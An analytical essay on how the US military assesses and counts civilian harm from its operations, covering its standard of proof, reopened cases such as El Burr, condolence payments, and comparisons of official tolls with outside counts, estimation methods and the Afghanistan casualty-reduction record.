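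Under the instruction, assessments should be prompt, but commanders set any deadlines. In its quarterly report, the command should list the result of each finished case under a tracking number and briefly explain any rejection. Commanders can leave cases out of the report for several reasons, including secrecy and the privacy of the people involved.

### "More likely than not"

The assessors have to decide whether American operations more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Pentagon officials told McNerney and colleagues that they interpreted this as a probability of 51 percent. The instruction defines it as a comparison of evidence. An incident meets the standard if two things are true:

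1. There is reason to believe that civilians were killed or injured, and that US military operations were responsible.
2. The other available information does not give *greater* reason to believe that this did not happen.

On a literal reading, evenly balanced evidence is enough, as long as there was some initial reason to believe the report. The instruction also lets assessors conclude that harm occurred without examining imagery. If they can't establish an exact toll, they can give a range or only its upper end.

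The standard applies to the whole claim that somebody was hurt, that the person was a civilian, and that an American operation caused the harm. If each of these three parts is 75 percent likely and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, so the claim fails even though each part would pass by itself. In practice the parts are rarely independent, but several moderate doubts can still make a report fail when it has no single obvious flaw.

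McNerney and colleagues found that the military often applied a stricter test than its stated one, especially after strikes on buildings. If the military's own video showed no civilian casualties, staff tended to conclude that the report was not credible, even though video cannot show people inside a building.

US forces struck a school near Raqqa, in Syria, on 20 March 2017, believing that about 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. The military first rejected reports of civilian deaths because none of its imagery confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. After Human Rights Watch passed on its evidence, the military reversed its conclusion. In other cases, it did so only after finding more of its own footage.

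Aerial video that shows no casualties may be only weak evidence that nobody died. Suppose relatives' accounts make it 60 percent likely (odds of 1.5 to 1) that a strike on a house killed civilians, and that video would miss the casualties in nine out of ten such cases. If nobody had died, the video would never show casualties. Video showing none then multiplies the odds by 0.9, and the probability falls only to 57 percent, so the report still meets the standard. Over open ground, where the camera might miss casualties in one case out of ten, the same result would lower the probability to 13 percent.

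Assessors do not have to visit a site to conclude that civilians were harmed there. In its report on 2025, the Department of War accepted that three strikes in Yemen had harmed civilians. Its staff had used intelligence, imagery and open sources, but had not interviewed witnesses or visited the sites because the area was contested. In the same report, the department belatedly acknowledged that a ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018 had killed eight civilians and injured 14. For that assessment, staff also had interviews and site visits.

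Interviews with victims appear to be rare. In November 2024, Central Command gave a presentation on its first interview under the current policy with a person harmed in a US operation, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre, which advises the commands on civilian harm, had helped Central Command's staff assess whether the person was a civilian, prepare to ask about a traumatic event and contact NGOs.

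### Unreliable reports and disinformation

An enemy has a motive to invent civilian deaths or to describe dead fighters as civilians. The instruction therefore tells staff to consider the reliability of information when they receive a report, at the initial review and during the assessment. It doesn't prescribe a scoring system, but staff can compare separate accounts of the event, go back to the source, look for witnesses and check intelligence or social media. During the Yemen campaign of March to May 2025, the centre advised Central Command's cell on how to judge the reliability of local NGOs.

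The strike records are a useful check on a report. If the report gives the right time and place for an unannounced strike, its source probably knew something about the event. That doesn't establish who died, but it is a good reason to keep investigating, even if the source is hostile.

The military's own information can mislead in a different way. In Africa Command's cases, the dispute has usually been over whether the person killed was a civilian or a member of the militant group al-Shabaab. Officials told McNerney and colleagues that claims of civilian status were often easy to reject because intelligence reports described the target as a member. But if the same intelligence led to the strike, it can't independently confirm that the strike hit the right person. An error in that intelligence would lead the military to kill a civilian and then reject the family's report.

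Wording can also affect how a rejection comes across. Africa Command replaced the terms "credible" and "non-credible" with "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated" because the old terms had negative connotations, but it did not change the analysis behind the decision.

The most troubling provision lets commanders withhold information or delay publishing it to avoid amplifying "known or suspected disinformation". There are good reasons not to publicise a fabricated massacre, but the word "suspected" also lets a commander leave out a true report because of a suspicion that outsiders cannot examine.

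### Reopening a case: El Burr

A command must reopen an assessment or start an investigation if it receives new information that could change the result, or if other problems cast significant doubt on that result. If new information is merely consistent with the result, the command adds it to the file.

U.S. Africa Command has had to revise its account of one strike twice. On 1 April 2018 it bombed a pick-up truck near El Burr in Somalia, and the next day it announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later, after Amnesty International and members of Congress had pressed the command about civilian casualties, its commander had staff review the strikes in Somalia since 2017. The command then acknowledged that the strike had killed two civilians and four militants. It did not name the civilians, who were Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter,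 Mariam.

Luul's brother Abubakar told Al Jazeera that he wrote to the command through its website in 2019 and used its new reporting portal in 2020. He left his contact details but received no reply. The portal was in English, which most Somalis do not speak, and al-Shabaab restricts smartphones and internet access in the areas where most strikes take place. The command later said it preferred to communicate through the families' representatives. Abubakar replied that his family had no representative until 2023, when the legal organisation Humanus took the case.

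Civil society organisations eventually gave the command information that persuaded it to reexamine the strike. Its staff reviewed the earlier assessments, examined the strike video with new methods, and interviewed people who knew about the event or had relevant expertise. In August 2025, U.S. Africa Command (2025) announced that the strike had more likely than not killed a third civilian, whose death it had not known about. The Department of War's annual report describes him as a teenage male.

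The command did not disclose whether it was the new information, the interviews or the video that settled the matter. The case shows that reopening an assessment can work, but may take a lot of time and resources. The correction came more than seven years after the strike and followed work by organisations with far more resources than one bereaved brother. Old cases are difficult partly because staff who remember the operation move on. By late 2024 Africa Command was developing a protocol for investigating events more than five years old.

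### Harm without a verdict on blame

An assessment establishes whether an American operation harmed civilians and, if possible, how. It does not determine whether anyone acted unlawfully. The coalition's earlier policy for Iraq and Syria excluded "culpability, or criminal liability" from its assessments.

Whether a strike killed a family depends on what happened on the ground, but whether it was lawful also depends on what the commander knew beforehand, what precautions were feasible, and how the expected harm to civilians compared with the military advantage.

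Finding that civilians were harmed also calls for less proof than finding someone guilty of a crime. A 51 percent probability may be enough to justify offering condolences or changing a procedure, but it is not enough to send someone to prison. If every finding of harm implied guilt, assessors would probably demand much stronger evidence before accepting one.

Another argument is that people are more forthcoming when a report is not an accusation. Formal investigations carry a "stigma of wrongdoing", according to McNerney and colleagues, and the military restricts who can see the results. Some people involved in an incident never saw the findings and so could not learn from them. This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not measure how many more incidents troops report when reports do not assign blame.

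A commander can order an investigation if the assessment leaves important questions open, if there may have been misconduct, or if the case is complex or significant enough to warrant one. Assessors who find credible information about a possible violation of the law of war must report it to their superiors. If they find credible information that a crime caused the harm, they must immediately stop the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify criminal investigators.

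Critics object that the military can admit a death without holding anyone responsible. The Pentagon's investigation of the El Burr strike, obtained by The Intercept, accepted that a woman and child had died but found that the troops had followed standard procedures. According to The Intercept, the troops had mistaken the two for an adult man and never knew how many people they had killed. Abubakar believes that the Americans recognised a woman and child leaving the truck and then fired again. Confirming that two civilians died does not settle this allegation about what the operators saw and intended.

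The separation is still worth keeping because many families would otherwise wait even longer for an acknowledgement. But it is fair only if someone outside the strike unit also examines conduct when there is reason to. The El Burr investigation asked whether anyone broke standard procedures, which was not enough if the procedures themselves allowed troops to mistake a mother and her daughter for a man.

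### Assessment in a large war

Investigating incidents one by one takes a lot of work. After a series of strikes in Iraq, ten people worked full time to reconstruct three days of operations so the coalition could tell whether one of its bombs had hit a particular building. In August 2026, more than a year after the Yemen campaign ended, Central Command still had 15 cases open from it. An official told The Intercept (2026) that this "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran".

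A war with Russia or China could produce that many reports in an hour. An officer at European Command told McNerney and colleagues that the pace of such a war "will not allow for timely investigations into each and every allegation". American forces might not control the ground or the air, and both sides would use civilian deaths in propaganda. Staff at Indo-Pacific Command expected an invasion of South Korea to cause enormous civilian casualties in Seoul within hours.

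The Pentagon's 2022 action plan called for the department to be ready to respond to civilian harm in any operating environment. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation CNA, examines how to do this. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (Lewis, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-day wargame that CNA ran in Honolulu in February 2025. The 25 participants worked through scenarios set in a future war in the Pacific and considered questions such as how to assess the effects of operations on civilians.

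Instruction 3000.17 requires the most detailed assessment that is practicable, but allows commanders to choose its scale. They can assess:

- a single operation, such as one air strike
- a set of connected operations, such as a large raid
- a sequence of operations in one area
- a still broader series over a longer period.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, studied how to assess civilian harm in larger wars for the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. It drew on more than 25 expert interviews, literature and case studies. According to the Department of War's summary, the institute concluded that large wars may require "macro-level" assessments. Commanders would choose a method based on how freely their forces could operate, the pace and violence of the fighting, and the data available. The institute also recommended using AI to analyse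 data, getting more information from allies and NGOs, and using the results in planning and targeting.

A random sample is one way to make such an estimate. Suppose a force has struck 1,000 buildings and has time to examine 100 of them, chosen at random. If it finds 24 civilian deaths, it can estimate 240 deaths across all 1,000 buildings. The estimate would be rough. If the number of deaths per building had a standard deviation of one, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 190 deaths in either direction. Still, the force would know that the true total was unlikely to be close to zero, and with a larger sample it could identify which weapons or types of target were causing the most harm.

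A family from one of the other 900 buildings would learn nothing about its own case. A sample is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because it may not include the one building with 100 people in the basement. Aggregate methods would be most useful alongside individual assessments of the worst incidents and of cases where somebody has come forward with evidence. Pooled complaints about an AI system would also be most useful alongside individual assessments, because they could reveal a fault without giving any one person an answer.

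### What the victims receive

The commander decides whether and how to respond to a finding of harm. A US Department of Defense instruction lists the options: acknowledgement and condolences, money, medical care, repairs, removal of unexploded weapons, and memorial events. Laws on eligibility and funding limit some of these, particularly medical care and repairs. Commanders can respond before an assessment is complete, and may help a whole community if they can't reach each victim. The instruction gives victims no right they can enforce in court.

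Any money the military gives the family is an ex gratia payment, a voluntary gesture of condolence that admits no fault and is not meant to compensate them for their loss. The US Department of Defense issued interim rules for these payments in June 2020. The title on its policy page refers to payments to "Friendly Civilians", so being a civilian may not be enough to qualify.

Congress has made up to $3 million a year available for amends payments. The Intercept (2024) reported that this amounted to $15 million between 2020 and May 2024, and that Luul's family had received nothing. The Pentagon made no payments in 2020 and one in 2021, according to Just Security's *Under the Pentagon’s New Civilian Harm Action Plan*, and none in 2022, according to The Nation (2024). CIVIC and other organisations wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to ask for amends in unresolved cases.

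Payments had been more common while the United States had troops throughout Afghanistan. In 2019 the Pentagon made 611 payments worth $1,644,116, an average of about $2,700, and all but six were in Afghanistan. But Defense One (2020) found that only 71 were for deaths or injuries that US forces had caused. Another 336 were for damaged property, and more than 200 went to Afghans hurt while helping American forces, or to the survivors of those killed. US air strikes in Afghanistan caused more than 750 documented civilian casualties that year.

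The Department of War accepted reports of civilian harm from three 2025 strikes in Yemen, which killed 153 civilians, but decided that ex gratia payments were "not appropriate". It used the same sentence for each strike and gave no reason. Practical obstacles may have played a part, since the Houthi movement, the target of the strikes, controls much of the country. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the department looked for a safe way to pay.

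Africa Command refused to pay Luul's family, calling a payment "not feasible" in a September 2025 letter to Humanus. It told Al Jazeera that armed groups might confiscate, extort or tax the money. It gave the same answer to the Kusow family, whose house in Jilib it hit in February 2020. The command first announced that it had killed a terrorist there, but later accepted that the strike had killed one civilian and injured three. A 17-year-old girl died, and two of her sisters and a 74-year-old woman were injured.

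Extortion is a danger in parts of Somalia, but Abubakar pointed out that the United States sends millions of dollars in aid to the country each year despite that risk. The command could at least have discussed payment methods with the families, since the instruction encourages commanders to consult affected people where practicable.

Relatives have asked for more than money. The Intercept's *U.S. Has Never Apologized to Somali Drone Strike Victims* (2024) described a report in which families set out their own ideas of justice. The Pentagon had no response. Africa Command did publish condolences when it accepted the third El Burr death in 2025. In letters written on 3 September, the day its commander arrived in Mogadishu to meet Somali leaders, it also told the families' lawyers that its staff could not meet them because of the security situation in Somalia.

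## How much harm official assessments miss

The United States bombed Yemen for 53 days in the spring of 2025, and at least four organisations have counted the civilians it killed. The Department of War accepts that three strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. In February 2026 it was still assessing 15 other incidents that NGOs had raised. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents.

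Two organizations that specialize in Yemen reached totals similar to Airwars'. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), which also covers earlier strikes, reports 208 deaths and 341 injuries from the 2025 campaign. Its field researchers visited several sites and interviewed 59 people, including survivors, relatives and first responders. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 deaths and 467 injuries. The official death toll is between 64 and 74 percent of the outside figures.

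Most of the gap comes from incidents that the department hasn't accepted. It has accepted three, and its death tolls for two of them are close to those of Airwars. It accepts five deaths in Sanaa, where Airwars initially found three or four, and 80 at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars found at least 84. Subtracting the official total from Airwars' leaves 71 deaths in 27 other incidents, an average of fewer than three per incident. Even if all 15 open cases are on Airwars' list, at least 12 of the incidents on that list are neither accepted nor under assessment, and the department's annual report doesn't explain what happened to them.

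The report also contains a mistake about the third strike, in Saada. A table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The report's totals of 153 killed and 243 injured use the table's figures. With the text's figures, they would be 132 and 264. The table is probably correct, because Houthi authorities announced 68 deaths and 47 injuries at the time.

The gap used to be much wider. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* compares official and Airwars figures for the first two years of the war against Islamic State, and McNerney and colleagues made similar comparisons for Syria and Afghanistan in 2019.

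| Campaign | Official deaths | Outside count | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, first two years | 152 | at least 1,500 | about 10% |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 | 2 to 4% |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 | 19% |
| Yemen, spring 2025 | 153 | 208 to 238 | 64 to 74% |

Better assessment may explain some of the improvement, but two very large strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths in Yemen. The military would have found it hard to overlook either of them. If it had accepted only the Sanaa strike, the official share would have been about 2 percent.

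### Tests of the official figures

When two counts differ, some of the best evidence about which one is wrong comes from people who visited the bombed sites.

In *The Uncounted* (The New York Times, 2017), the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to examine every air strike that had hit three parts of northern Iraq while Islamic State ruled them: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul called Aden. At 103 sites they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They checked every allegation with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

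Iraqi aircraft had bombed the same places, so the reporters asked US Air Force analysts to compare the 103 locations with the coalition's strike log. The analysts found a logged strike within 50 metres of 30 sites, and six of these strikes had together killed at least 21 civilians. Within 600 metres, they found strikes near 65 sites, and 15 of these strikes had killed at least 54 civilians in total. With either limit, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. That rate is 31 times the one in the coalition's own data, which recorded civilian deaths in only 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

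That ratio may not hold for the whole war. All three areas were settlements, while the official rate covered strikes everywhere in Iraq, including any on open ground with few civilians. On the other hand, the sample left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most deaths, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders were authorised to call them in. The discrepancy was also large in the town of Qaiyara. The coalition said it had killed one civilian in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none, but the reporters found that air strikes had killed 43 civilians in the town centre alone.

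Khan also obtained many of the military's assessments through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports, or 16 percent. The Times visited the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

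Even when the military accepted a report, the official death toll was often too low. Journalists or NGOs had already investigated about 37 percent of the accepted cases on the ground, and in those cases the official tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases that the Times checked, it found nearly twice as many casualties as the military had acknowledged. The difference was far greater in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, which US special forces bombed in July 2016. The military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. The Times documented more than 120 civilian deaths and found that families had been sheltering in the houses.

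Khan had access to fewer than half of the assessments, and her team could check only the places it could reach, so these figures are not precise estimates for the whole campaign. The 2017 survey and the 2021 review also share an author. But they tested different things, and ground visits in both revealed many deaths that the military had not counted.

Military investigators seldom visited the sites of reported civilian harm, even in wars where the United States had many troops on the ground. *In Search of Answers*, published in 2020 by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent (The Intercept, 2020). US Central Command released the records, and most came from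 the army's standard procedure for formal investigations, according to War on the Rocks. These investigations should have been more thorough than the quicker assessments that Khan obtained. In her 1,311 files, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases.

McNerney and colleagues had better access to official records than the other researchers. For their 2022 study, they collected more than 3,000 assessments, investigations and related documents, some not public, and analysed a random sample. They concluded that the military applied a stricter standard of proof than it stated, which led to systematic undercounting in some cases, but they didn't estimate how many deaths the military had missed overall.

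These studies describe an older system, so old rejection rates are a poor guide to what happens to a report today. According to *Towards Accountability* (2024), recent research and reporting on flawed investigations led to the Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm. The 2023 instruction addressed several of the problems in Khan's files, where units had often investigated their own strikes. But some habits have persisted, and the military accepted all three Yemen strikes without interviewing any witnesses.

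### Where reports are lost

Khan gives approximate reasons for the rejections in her files, which makes it possible to follow a typical batch. Out of every 100 reports:

- The military accepted about 16.
- It closed about 21 because they lacked basic information, such as a specific location or a time frame of 48 hours.
- It rejected at least 42 because staff found no matching strike, or found too many possible matches and had too little detail to choose between them.
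- It rejected the remaining 21 or fewer for other reasons, such as video that showed no casualties.

At least three-quarters of the rejections therefore came from matching problems or missing details. Most reports never reached video review.

Many deaths don't appear in these figures because nobody reported them. In Qaiyara, 11-year-old Wiham hid under the stairs with six siblings and cousins when she heard aircraft. A strike brought the staircase down on them and killed Riam, who was eight, and Daoud, who was five. Neighbours helped rescue the children, and everyone agreed on what had happened. Yet The New York Times found that nobody had reported the deaths, no public database included them, and the coalition had not investigated.

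The military is good at noticing when it hits one or two people in the open, but it is much more likely to miss casualties inside a building full of families. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which, in 19 of 21 cases, ground investigators found civilian casualties that analysts of aerial video had missed. They also cite a 2018 review by the Pentagon's Joint Staff of 191 incidents that the military had accepted in the war against Islamic State. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of these incidents, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

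Even reports that reach the military may be rejected because its own strike log is wrong. An Air Force captain who assessed allegations told The New York Times, "We have 100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed." When the reporters then asked about Qaiyara's water plant, analysts said the coalition was unlikely to have hit it because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. The coalition had itself uploaded a video of a direct hit. The same thing happened with the town's main bridge, where the nearest logged strike was 150 metres away. A spokesman said the coalition had carried out several strikes within an hour and recorded only one in the official log.

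Staff sometimes had enough detail but misunderstood it. In January 2017 people reported on social media that an air strike had hit a funeral in western Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case for lack of information. But Muslim funerals are rarely held at cemeteries, and a video posted with the first reports showed the entrance to a house. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, and Khan found that the bomb had killed 11 people there.

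An interview could have kept other reports from being rejected. Air strikes on the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians on 6 January 2017. Assessors found the right strike but rejected the report because they saw no dead civilians in 82 seconds of video. They acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after the Times had pressed them for years. Survivors can also correct the military's idea of whom it hit. According to Khan, the military attributed 4 percent of cases in its records to mistaken identity, but it was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents the Times investigated on the ground.

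The military can even lose a report after accepting it. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Its staff concluded within six weeks that the strike had more likely than not killed civilians. Nobody told Razzo, who was sending the US embassy in Baghdad satellite images and photographs of the dead. When The New York Times asked about the strike more than a year later, a press officer replied, "There is nothing in the historical log for 20 SEP 2015." The coalition had also left the deaths out of its public total, an omission it blamed on "an administrative oversight".

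### What happened to Airwars' answers

For several years the coalition against Islamic State formally asked Airwars for details about individual cases, such as the coordinates of a building or the number of people killed in a particular neighbourhood. Airwars searched its archive and replied, but did not learn how the coalition used most of the answers until the Times published the assessments.

Airwars then selected 91 incidents from December 2016 to October 2017 that the coalition had asked about, and matched 70 of them to the published files. Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* reports that the coalition had accepted three of the 70 and rejected 67. Only seven had gone beyond the initial checklist, on which a single "no" was enough to reject a report.

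In at least 18 cases, the coalition had rejected the report before Airwars replied, and Airwars found no evidence that the coalition reopened any of them. One concerned an apparent strike near a roundabout in Tabqa, Syria, that reportedly killed three civilians in April 2017. The coalition asked for coordinates that November. Airwars sent a satellite image and narrowed the location to an area of 350 by 260 metres, but assessors had already closed the case because the location was too vague.

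In another 15 cases, the coalition closed the assessment rather than search several areas. After strikes in eastern Mosul on 3 January 2017 reportedly killed up to 22 civilians, the coalition asked Airwars which casualties occurred in which of three neighbourhoods. Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The coalition rejected the report because it had not struck Mushayrifa, one of the other two.

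The 4 percent acceptance rate was well below the 16 percent in Khan's files, perhaps partly because the coalition asked for help with reports that already lacked detail. But that doesn't explain why the coalition closed cases while it was still waiting for answers to its own questions.

The exchange worked as intended at least once. The coalition had rejected claims about a series of strikes on Tabqa on 21 March 2017, but Airwars then supplied their locations. Coalition staff searched their database again, found three matching strikes and concluded that two had harmed civilians. They accepted one death and one injury, while local people had reported 10 to 20 deaths. The locations helped the coalition find the strikes, but it still had to establish who had been there.

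### Deaths that fall outside the definition

When a count excludes some of the dead by definition, better evidence can't correct it. In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that it said were smuggling drugs. Turse (2026) reports in *Total Whitewash* that the attacks killed more than 120 people in 2025 and more than 220 in total by August 2026. The Department of War concluded that its operations in the region caused no civilian casualties in 2025.

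The department counts only casualties among "civilians who are protected as such", and says people lose this protection by engaging in hostilities. It describes the campaign's targets as "narco-terrorists". It does not explain how it classified each person on the boats, but refers readers to the chapter on civilians and combatants in its law of war manual. The Trump administration had told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that it regarded suspected smugglers as unlawful combatants. On that view, their deaths do not count as civilian casualties.

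Critics argue that the dead were civilians, because drug smuggling is a crime and doesn't make somebody a fighter in a war. Turse writes that experts have called the attacks extrajudicial killings or outright murder, and that the administration has provided no evidence for its claims about the victims. One government official told him that those claims have "absolutely no credibility".

Even if there is an armed conflict, the conclusion that no civilians died depends on who was aboard. According to Turse, a senior Joint Staff officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. A trafficked passenger who took no part in hostilities would still be a civilian. To rule out civilian deaths, the department would therefore need a legal theory about cartels and also evidence about each passenger, which its annual report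 does not contain.

A less controversial rule limits the report to harm from weapons that US forces operated. If a partner's aircraft carries out a strike using American intelligence, the report excludes any deaths, and the partner may not count them either. McNerney and colleagues found that the coalition in Iraq forwarded reports to the Iraqi military if Iraqi forces might have been responsible, but did not follow up to learn what the Iraqis concluded.

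Monitoring groups reduce this problem by recording a death separately from the victim's status, so readers who disagree about the status can still find the death. An AI developer would need a similar rule, because if it counted only harm to its customers, it could truthfully report no incidents while its product was hurting many other people.

### Estimating what is on neither list

The two-list method for estimating unrecorded deaths also works for incidents. Suppose a monitoring group has recorded 60 incidents in a campaign and the military has accepted 30, with 20 incidents on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 30 / 20 = 90.

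| | On the military's list | Not on the military's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the group's list | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not on the group's list | 10 | 20 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The two lists contain 70 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 20 on neither.

The two lists are often not independent, because monitoring groups send their findings to the military. If 10 of the 20 shared incidents are on the military's list only because the group reported them, then without those referrals the military would have 20 incidents, 10 of them on both lists. The estimate would then be 60 × 20 / 10 = 120 incidents. The two lists would still cover 70 incidents, so 50 would be on neither. The original estimate was too low because the referrals made the group's coverage look better than it was.

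Yemen shows how badly this formula can fail. Airwars listed 30 incidents there, and the military accepted three, all of which Airwars had referred to it. Since all three are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 30 × 3 / 3 = 30. That would mean Airwars had missed nothing, which is very unlikely in a campaign that reached areas where few people could safely report a death.

Large incidents cause a similar error even without referrals. A strike that kills 80 people becomes widely known, so it is likely to be on both lists, while a strike that kills one farmer may be on neither. Statisticians can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for large and small incidents if there are enough of each.

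Other problems push the estimate up. The military tends to notice casualties in the open, while outsiders are better at finding those inside buildings. If each list consists mainly of what the other side misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. If different dates or spellings prevent five of the 20 shared incidents from being matched, the estimate rises from 90 to 120. Each false report on the group's list also adds 1.5 incidents to the estimate in this example.

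A two-list estimate is therefore most useful when somebody has recorded how each incident reached each list. If the military published the original source of every report it accepts, an analyst could remove the referrals before calculating the overlap.

### The military's reply

The military's main defence is that it has information outsiders lack. The Department of War says its assessments draw on operational planning data and intelligence as well as information from NGOs, and that media reports and interviews alone can be incomplete or inaccurate. In 2017, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition against Islamic State, called reports of civilian casualties in that war "vastly inflated" and said critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources.

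Some of this is true. Besides its strike log, the military may hold intercepted messages or other evidence that a man described by his neighbours as a civilian was a fighter. Airwars cannot check such evidence, and its researchers may sometimes count a fighter as a civilian.

But secret intelligence is much less useful for establishing who was inside a building, and ground investigations have most often contradicted the military on this point. The intelligence can also be wrong. In the Razzo case, the coalition had received reports that the family's homes were an Islamic State command centre. It filmed them for 95 minutes over three days, saw no women or children outdoors, and took this as support for its view. But women in the city rarely went out, and the coalition did most of the filming in fierce afternoon heat.

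Officers also point out that they can't always send investigators into hostile territory. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, gave Khan this reason for the lack of site visits and interviews. It is a good reason for not visiting a site during a battle, but a weaker one for not phoning survivors or returning after the fighting has moved on. Khan and her colleagues reached many of the same places within a few years.

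Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the Middle East, was more open to outside evidence than Townsend. He told The New York Times in 2017 that his staff saw what they could "from altitude", while the reporters had talked to people on the ground, and that finding the truth required both. The military's extra information can also raise a death toll, as in Sanaa, where the department accepted more deaths than Airwars had first reported.

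## How findings change later operations

When a command accepts that it killed a civilian, it has learned about one event. To protect other people, its staff still have to find the cause, check whether that cause recurs, change something in response and see whether harm falls.

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint shoot a driver who failed to stop, and assessors conclude that he was a civilian. If he was drunk, the force may have little to learn from the case. If he couldn't see the warning signs in the dark, staff should check the records of other checkpoint shootings for bad lighting. If bad lighting is common, the force can put up lights, change the rule on when soldiers may fire, or train them to expect confused drivers. Other errors can be fixed by correcting a database, such as when a map labels a clinic as a warehouse.

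Staff can't easily tell whether a change has worked. If shootings fall from 12 in one quarter to six in the next, the fall may be due to chance. With the same underlying risk in both quarters, a split at least that favourable would happen about one time in eight. A fall from 48 in one year to 24 in the next would happen by chance only about once in 300 times. Staff also have to allow for the number of checkpoints and for changes in reporting. If shootings fall from 100 to 70 while troops go from reporting 40 percent of them to 60 percent, the recorded number rises from 40 to 42. An outside count helps because it doesn't depend on the troops' willingness to report.

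### Afghanistan, 2008 to 2012

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan is the fullest example of a military taking all of these steps. Units sent its tracking cell in Kabul a short report soon after an incident and a more detailed one later. Because the cell kept all the reports together, its staff could compare incidents that local commanders had seen only one at a time.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths in 2008 to international and Afghan government forces, including 552 from air strikes. Shootings at checkpoints and near convoys usually killed only one or two people, but they kept happening. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in June 2009, told troops in 2010 that they had shot "an amazing number of people" in this way and that, as far as he knew, none had turned out to be a threat. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis led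 for the US military in 2010, found that troops often mistook civilians' ordinary behaviour for a sign of hostile intent.

From 2011, the cell's larger successor, the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, studied particular causes of civilian casualties, discussed them with the UN and aid organisations, and recommended changes.

Four commanders issued orders that bear on these causes:

- In September 2008, after Azizabad, General David McKiernan told troops to use force proportionately and to let Afghan forces lead searches of homes.
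- In July 2009 McChrystal told leaders at all levels to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be.
- In August 2010 General David Petraeus required whoever approved a strike to establish first that no civilians were present, with exceptions for troops at risk.
- In June 2012, after an air strike in Logar province killed 18 civilians, General John Allen barred the bombing of civilian homes except as a last resort in self-defence.

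The UN mission's annual reports give the number of civilians killed by international and Afghan government forces, and the US Air Force published the number of weapons that coalition aircraft released.

| Year | Civilian deaths, all causes | Deaths from air attacks | Weapons released (approx.) | Air deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | 5,100 | 10.9 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 4,200 | 8.6 |
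| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 5,100 | 3.4 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | 5,400 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | 4,100 | 3.1 |

Total deaths fell by 62 percent in four years and deaths from air attacks by 77 percent. The last column is a rough measure because the UN's figures include any deaths that Afghan government aircraft caused, but the Air Force's count doesn't include weapons from those aircraft.

### Whether tracking caused the fall

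A quieter war doesn't explain these figures, since the UN counted 1,160 civilians killed by insurgents in 2008 and 2,179 in 2012. Less bombing doesn't explain the early decline either, because coalition aircraft released about as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008 but killed less than a third as many civilians. It does account for roughly three-quarters of the fall in deaths from air attacks in 2012. The coalition released 4,100 weapons that year, which would have killed about 142 people at 2011's rate of civilian deaths per weapon.

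Other changes in the same period may also have affected civilian harm. The United States roughly tripled its troops between late 2008 and 2010, which could have increased harm by causing more firefights or reduced it by making units less dependent on air support. The coalition also acquired more surveillance drones, so crews could often watch a house for longer before a strike. Every province came under the new orders at once, so there is no comparison group.

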